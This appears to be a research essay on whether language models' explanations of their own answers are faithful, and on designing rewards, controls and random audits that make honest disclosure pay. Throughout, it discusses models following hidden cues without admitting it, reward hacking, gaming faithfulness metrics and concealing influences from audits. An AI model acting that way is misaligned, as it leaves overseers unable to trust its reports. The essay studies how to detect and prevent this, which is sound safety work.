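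The scores near zero look worse than they are, because diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure and the last two metrics probably tied on nearly every pair. Both explanations support "No", so they help a simulator equally, and neither is likely to mention a randomly inserted word. Yes-or-no versions of the other metrics had the same problem. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.008 as a yes-or-no test and 0.824 when it measured the change in the answer's probability.

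A metric that scores the unfaithful explanation higher is more harmful than one that scores both the same. On the same fact-checking task, the filler-token test scored only 0.280 with Gemma, so using it as a reward would mostly have favoured the unfaithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting reasoning short can produce odd text that disturbs a model whether or not the explanation was faithful. The row of dots used in the filler-token test may have the same effect.

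One weakness of the benchmark is that planting a fact in a model doesn't always work. Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each altered model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogy task, so they are hard to interpret. The benchmark also leaves out correlational scores such as phi-CCT and simulators that predict answers to changed questions, so it gives little direct evidence about the most promising rewards.

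Metrics can also disagree about the same text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied other tests to reasoning that did not mention an influential hint. Replacing this reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The metrics disagree partly because they define faithfulness differently. Replacing the reasoning tests whether it affects the answer (causal faithfulness), while checking for the hint tests whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer (explanatory faithfulness).

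### Is it only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine the computation that produced them. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the parts of the network that write the explanation might not overlap with the parts that choose the answer. When they ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test. They proposed CC-SHAP as a step towards examining the model's internals, but they count it as a measure of self-consistency too.

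The objection is right about the mechanism, but experiments that change the input provide stronger evidence than it implies. If adding the professor's hint changes the answer and nothing else differs, the hint caused the change, whatever happened inside the network. An explanation that names the hint then agrees with an experimental result, not just with another of the model's statements. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a similar experiment on intermediate reasoning. The model writes a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule specifies which decision should follow from it. The model's decision could match the rule by coincidence, because the model may have reached it directly from the question. The researchers therefore edit the intermediate result and check whether the decision changes as the rule requires.

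A report can be correct without being grounded, which Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) define in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* as being caused by the process it describes. For example, a model that mentions the professor whenever its answer matches the hint may often be right, but its reports aren't grounded. Grounding matters most in cases that nobody can test, where that rule of thumb may stop working.

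### Planting a preference and asking about it

Another way to obtain a known truth is to train a preference into a model and then ask the model to report it, as in the coin experiment by Pres and colleagues. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented 100 choice problems, each with its own character, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options in each problem differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and generated 50 choices that followed from those weights. They trained the models on these 5,000 choices without showing them the weights.

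Afterwards, Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, and the answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Answers from the original models, which had not learned the preferences, correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the higher correlations.

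They then trained the models to report the planted weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Even perfect reports of the planted weights would score close to this rather than 1, because the models' choices didn't follow those weights exactly.

The training also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most encouraging result, but part of the gain may come from better guesses about the characters, since a model can use common sense to guess, for example, what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal.

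### Why planted reasons may be easier to report

Training a model to have a preference may also teach it to report that preference, without the report depending on the preference itself. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, a model trained to take risks might separately learn to call itself a risk-taker. The tendency and the description would appear together in the experiment, but the description might not follow the behaviour in new situations. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out.

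Atkinson and colleagues found that a model can learn a behaviour without learning to report it accurately. They repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models, without training them on reports. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with four and eight billion parameters also learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices, for reasons that remain unexplained.

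They also looked for grounding inside the network. They trained small sets of added weights on new characters, then estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. The method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, which would help with claims that are hard to check. But the two groups' similarities overlap, so a low similarity is weak evidence that any one model reports inaccurately.

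Even when researchers plant the reason for a model's answer, how often the model discloses it depends heavily on which reason they plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers 163 models with planted biases in clinical decisions. When a model gave the biased answer, its reasoning used the biasing feature in 79% of cases for a bias about race, 44% for one about gender and 9% for one about age. A study that planted only the race bias would have reached a very different conclusion from one that planted only the age bias.

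A self-report may also repeat the training examples instead of describing the model's behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore separates narrow reports, such as a model's statement that it can say the moon is made of cheese, from broad ones, such as "I give false information". Only the broad report gives an auditor information that isn't obvious from the training data.

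The evidence is much weaker for tendencies that nobody planted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each school subject. On average, the predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models seem to have described AI assistants in general.

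These questions concern rates over many cases, which may be harder to report than the reason for one answer. But the planted experiments were unusually easy in one respect, because the question listed the five attributes and the model only had to weigh them. A model explaining an ordinary decision must first work out which factors mattered.

### Does the gain survive further training?

Developers often continue training a model on tasks after they have trained its explanations, and the later training may undo the gain. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with a method called verbalization fine-tuning. They collected cases where a cue had changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer but the model had not mentioned the cue. Another model then edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that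 it gave the cue as the reason for the new answer. They trained Llama on the edited reasoning with supervised fine-tuning, using two kinds of cue.

Turpin and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers compared their method with reinforcement learning alone and with training the model to ignore cues before reinforcement learning. The results below are for five kinds of cue that appeared in the reinforcement learning but not in the fine-tuning.

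| Earlier training | Unacknowledged cue-following before RL | Unacknowledged cue-following after RL | Acknowledgement rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% | 11% |
| Ignoring cues | 2.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Acknowledging cues | 6% | 6% | 94% |

The first two columns of figures give the share of all answers that followed a cue without acknowledging it. Before reinforcement learning, training to ignore cues looked best. Afterwards, it was the worst, because all three models had learned to follow the cues almost every time. Only the model that had learned to acknowledge cues still did so, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning.

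However, much of the final rate may reflect the model admitting influence regardless of whether a cue changed its answer. Once a model follows every cue, admitting influence every time is correct. Turpin and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the acknowledgement rate and the share of uninfluenced answers without a false admission. It rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began admitting influence almost every time. Guessing would score 50%. The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often included both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have given, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a hint.

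The result therefore shows that a model's tendency to disclose can persist under strong pressure to cheat, at least when disclosure carries no penalty. It doesn't show that the model can still accurately identify which cues mattered. A better test would mix cues that raise the reward with cues that don't, so that the model would have to keep distinguishing between them.

### Controls for a convincing study

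The experiments so far suggest eight controls, each aimed at a particular way of raising the score.

| Control | How to apply it | Gaming it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare explanations of similar length | Adding detail until something earns credit, or saying little to avoid errors |
| Copying | Measure how much of the prompt the explanation repeats | Mentioning every possible factor |
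| False-admission rate | Include factors that did not change the answer | Confessing to everything |
| No-explanation baseline | Predict the model from the question and answer alone | Making the behaviour more predictable |
| Label-leakage baseline | Replace the explanation with a bare statement of the label | Giving away the answer instead of the reasons |
| Unseen judge | Score with a judge or simulator from outside training | Exploiting one judge's errors or using a private code |
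| Unseen kind of counterfactual | Test influences unlike those in training | Learning a stock phrase for a familiar hint |
| Behavioural drift | Compare each answer before and after training, with and without the factor | Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation |

Controlling for length requires an actual comparison, not just a word count, because a longer confession may mention more faults by being more thorough. This objection to OpenAI's results is unresolved. Researchers should also supplement the no-explanation baseline with an explanation written by another model, to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar used several such controls and found that most of their own positive correlations failed at least one.

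Counterfactuals used to test faithfulness should differ in kind from those used in training. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out cues were fairly similar to the training cues. Cheah and colleagues made a harder test by switching between random words and hints, training on one and testing on the other, and most of the gain disappeared.

Researchers now often report false admissions, but they commonly omit a label-leakage baseline and a full measure of drift. Cheah and colleagues, for example, did not measure drift, and others report only total accuracy, which can miss a false gain. Suppose a hint changes 300 of a model's answers and the model discloses the hint's influence in half of those cases. If training stops the model from following the hint in the 150 undisclosed cases, its disclosure rate rises from 50% to 100% with no new disclosures.

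Developers must also not use these controls in the reward or to choose which trained model to keep. A developer who does many training runs and keeps the model that passes every check has begun to optimise for passing the checks, and needs new ones to judge the result.

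## Can a reward be designed that leaves no profitable way to cheat?

A developer can use controls kept outside the reward to detect cheating, but would prefer a reward under which a model gains nothing by cheating. Two general results limit what any such reward can achieve.

### Unhackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the proxy reward used in training with the true reward the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

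"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that on the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for a full disclosure, 0.6 for a partial one and 0 for a false explanation, and that the proxy gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy ranks the three explanations correctly, but it can still misrank policies that mix them. A model that discloses fully 55% of the time and lies the rest of the time averages 0.55 on both the proxy and the true reward. A model that always discloses partially gets 0.5 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

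Full disclosure is still the best policy under both rewards, so the theorem allows rewards that make honesty optimal. But it rules out a guarantee that every increase in reward on the way to the optimum is a real improvement, which matters because training usually stops before getting there.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy and for nearly deterministic policies. The theorem also applies to any set that contains some policy and all small variations on it, so keeping a model close to its original behaviour doesn't avoid the problem.

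For a finite set of policies, they showed that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies must vary along more than one dimension, a condition their proof overlooked. For example, suppose three models are identical except that they name the professor 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Every reward then rises, falls or stays constant as that rate increases, so a proxy that isn't constant ranks the models either in the correct order or in reverse.

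In practice, a finite set could be a few finished models from which a developer chooses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a corrected proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable on that pair. The guarantee is modest because it covers none of the policies in between.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be. They also point out that a hackable reward doesn't have to lead to hacking. A developer can reasonably accept a reward that is hackable in this sense if the bad policies are hard to reach or only slightly worse.

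### When behaviour cannot reveal the reason

The other limit is what a reward can observe. Suppose every hint in a developer's tests is attributed to a professor and appears in the last line of the prompt. Model A follows suggestions from professors, and model B follows suggestions in the last line. Both models give the same answer to every test prompt.

Models A and B give the same answers to the same prompts, but A follows the professor and B follows the last line. A reward computed only from the prompts, answers and explanation must therefore give "I followed the professor" the same score for both models. If that score is higher than the score for "I followed the last line", B scores higher by lying. If it is lower, A does. If the two scores are equal, the reward gives neither model a reason to tell the truth.

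The developer can tell these two models apart by moving the professor to the top of the prompt. In other cases, no test can tell two mechanisms apart. For example, one program might check whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, while another divides by two and checks the remainder. Both programs give the same answer for every whole number.

Looking inside a model helps, but it may not show which explanation of its behaviour is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations per part. Tests that intervened on the network's internal states also failed to single out one algorithm. The number of valid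 explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Large language models may be different, but that would need evidence.

Méloux and colleagues note that several valid explanations of a model may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behavior and helps control it. This suggests rewarding claims that a test can settle. For example, models A and B can both truthfully say, "If you had deleted that line, I would have chosen C."

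### A combined design

The strongest behavioural reward would combine parts that researchers have mostly tested separately. Experiments cover some parts of the design proposed below, but nobody appears to have tested the whole.

1. Sample the model's answer to a question and store it. Update only the explanation, and penalise changes in the model's answers.
2. Have the model explain the stored answer in ordinary words.
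3. Draw edited versions of the question from a set the model hasn't seen. For each edit, a frozen reader model turns the explanation's claims into a probability q that the model will still give its original answer. Run the model on the edit, and let z be 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Charge the Brier penalty, (q − z)², which is proper and never exceeds 1.
5. Compare this with the penalty for q₀, the reader's forecast without the explanation.
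6. Reverse one claim in the explanation at a time, and check whether the reader's forecasts get worse.

The reward is

r = (q₀ − z)² − (q − z)².

If p is the true probability that the model keeps its answer, the expected reward is (q₀ − p)² − (q − p)².

Suppose that without the professor's hint, the model would still choose B 30% of the time, but the reader expects 80%. An explanation that attributes the choice to the hint and lowers the reader's forecast to 35% earns about 0.25. A textbook argument that leaves the forecast at 80% earns nothing. A denial that the hint mattered, if it raises the forecast to 95%, loses 0.17.

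| Step | Exploit it closes | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the answer | Changing behaviour to fit the explanation | A penalty on changes, and new labels if the answers drift | Shared weights can still change the answers |
| Explain afterwards | Steering the answer through the explanation | A separate explanation for each answer | Reasoning before the answer earns no reward for honesty |
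| Use hidden edits | Writing for a known test | Writing the edits and rerunning the model | Influences that no edit tests |
| Apply the Brier rule | Overstating or understating an influence | Little reward for small improvements | Errors in how the reader interprets words |
| Subtract the baseline | Taking credit for what the reader already knew | One more forecast per edit | General knowledge can still earn a reward |
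| Reverse claims | Adding false details that affect nothing | One more forecast per claim and edit | False claims that lead to correct forecasts |

Writing good edits probably takes the most effort. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

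Each investigation tests 5 to 15 edits and costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Investigating 6,000 training questions would cost $6,000 to $12,000, or at most about $1,200 with the cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per edit to measure rates accurately. The Brier rule gives the right incentive with one response per edit, though the reward is noisier.

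If all the explanations in a GRPO group concern the same answer and edits, the baseline has no effect on training, because it is the same for each explanation and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. It is still essential for measuring progress. Without it, always predicting no change scores well when influence is rare, as it did under the agreement reward.

Reversing claims works better as an occasional check than as part of the reward. With five claims per explanation, it multiplies the reader's work by six. When Dingeto rewarded a similar property directly, the model repackaged its sentences without making more of its claims matter. A reversal also shows only that the reader used a claim, not that the claim is true. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the preferences of reward models, tests claims more directly by adding the claimed factor to a response, or removing it,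 and checking whether the reward changes as the explanation predicts.

### What the partial tests found

Forecasts are the best-tested part of the design. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models from three open families to predict their own behaviour. In some tasks the models had to give a probability, such as the chance that an edit would change the answer, and the reward was lower when the squared error was higher. The models improved overall relative to simple baselines, and some of the improvement transferred to new tasks. Most of the labels came from the original model, so the training only partly resembles the first step.

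Models' predictions of their own behaviour could be much more accurate. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, although both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The training improved their predictions on conversations from a new source and on hint tests, which it had not targeted. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the skill may not depend on self-knowledge.

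Training on written explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific predictions were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the models to imitate the investigator's explanations, whereas the combined reward would penalise wrong predictions directly. It might therefore do better, but turning prose into forecasts is the least tested part of the design.

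### Rewarding the effort to find out

A scoring rule can make honesty the highest-scoring strategy without giving a language model much reason to learn anything. If the model knows only that hints change 20% of its answers, saying "20%" every time is honest. Doing better might require longer reasoning, or many training steps spent on a skill that earns little reward at first.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper scoring rule that most rewards forecasters for investigating before they report. They maximised the difference in expected score between a forecaster who investigates and one who reports only what was known beforehand. They limited scores to a fixed range, since otherwise a designer could strengthen any incentive by multiplying all the scores.

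For a single yes-or-no question, the best rule pays for correctly saying whether the event is more or less likely than usual. If 20% of hints matter, it can pay

- 1 for saying "more likely" when the hint mattered;
- 0.25 for saying "less likely" when it didn't;
- 0 otherwise.

A model that doesn't investigate earns 0.2 on average with either report. Suppose reflection lets it distinguish hints with a 22% chance of mattering from equally common ones with an 18% chance. Its average reward then rises to 0.2125, a gain of 0.0125. Under the Brier rule, the same knowledge adds only 0.0004, about a thirtieth as much, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the noise in training.

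This also explains an advantage of the balanced data that Cheah and colleagues used. If 20% of insertions are influential, balancing makes each influential case count four times as much as each non-influential one, which gives the same incentive as the rewards above.

The drawback is that the rule distinguishes reports only by which side of 20% they fall on. Adding a small amount of the Brier rule makes the exact probability the single best report again. If the designer doesn't know the usual rate, the Brier rule is a reasonable choice on its own. Li, Hartline and colleagues proved that its incentive for effort is within a constant factor of the best that any single rule can guarantee without that knowledge.

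Explanations usually contain several claims, and averaging their scores weakens the incentive to investigate. Suppose an explanation has ten claims, each initially 50% likely to be true, and investigating gives the model a 10% chance of learning the truth about each one. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, investigating raises the average score by 0.05. If the model can choose which single claim is scored, it has a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer, and investigating raises its expected score by about 0.33.

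But for self-explanation, this choice would let a model select a harmless claim and leave out the professor. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies forecasters who decide how much effort to put into each task. Its approximately optimal rule can require several correct predictions instead of one. That would make selective reporting harder, but the designer should still choose at least some of the questions.

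### Random audits

The hidden edits won't test everything a model might conceal, so a developer could also investigate some explanations more thoroughly. Suppose that concealing an influence earns an extra 0.1, perhaps because readers prefer the explanation without it, and that audits catch 2% of concealments. A penalty F deters concealment if

0.02F > 0.1,

so it must be greater than 5. This calculation assumes that the model responds to expected reward. Training responds to the outputs it samples, which makes rare audits much less effective. If GRPO samples 16 explanations per prompt and the developer audits 2% of them at random, only about 28% of groups contain an audited one.

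Standard GRPO also limits the effect of a large penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an output's advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K in a group of K outputs. For 16 outputs, the limit is −3.75, whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000. If all 16 explanations conceal the influence and an audit catches one, GRPO discourages that explanation but encourages the other 15.

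Suppose instead that half of the 16 explanations conceal it, and that nothing else affects the reward. Without an audit, the advantages of the eight concealing explanations add up to about +7.7. If an audit catches one, even an enormous penalty can't bring the total below −2. Training therefore still favours concealment at an audit rate of 2%, however large the penalty. The developer would have to audit roughly 16% of explanations to reverse this.

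Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the effect of large penalties, but it also makes training noisier. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared audit schedules with the same expected penalty. They trained a small Qwen model on a flawed reward, which they sometimes replaced with a more accurate reward minus a penalty for exploiting the flaws. Judges then compared the trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning.

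| Audit rate | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The rare, severe fines produced advantages as low as −28.7, so a few outputs dominated the updates. With frequent, mild fines, the lowest advantage was −7.5. Frequent audits also made the rewards more accurate, but audits without fines had only a small effect, which suggests that most of the effect came from the fines.

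Choosing what to audit can help too. In programming tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues could check about a third of the solutions that passed a weak test. When they started with the groups with the fewest passing solutions, cheating almost disappeared within about ten training steps. When they checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of solutions were still cheating at the end. A cheat that few others in its group share receives the largest advantage, so catching it helps most. When they could check only a tenth of the passing solutions, the method failed.

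A model may also learn to avoid triggering a predictable audit rule. Wang and colleagues found a slight excess of outputs just below the threshold that triggered their targeted audits, though the evidence was weak.

In the combined design, all 16 explanations in a group concern one stored answer, so one investigation of that answer can check them all. The developer can therefore take a simpler approach and train explanations only on investigated prompts. If the investigation always finds the influence, any penalty above 0.1 makes concealment unprofitable. If it finds the influence only half the time, the penalty must exceed 0.2, and if it never finds the influence, no penalty will work.
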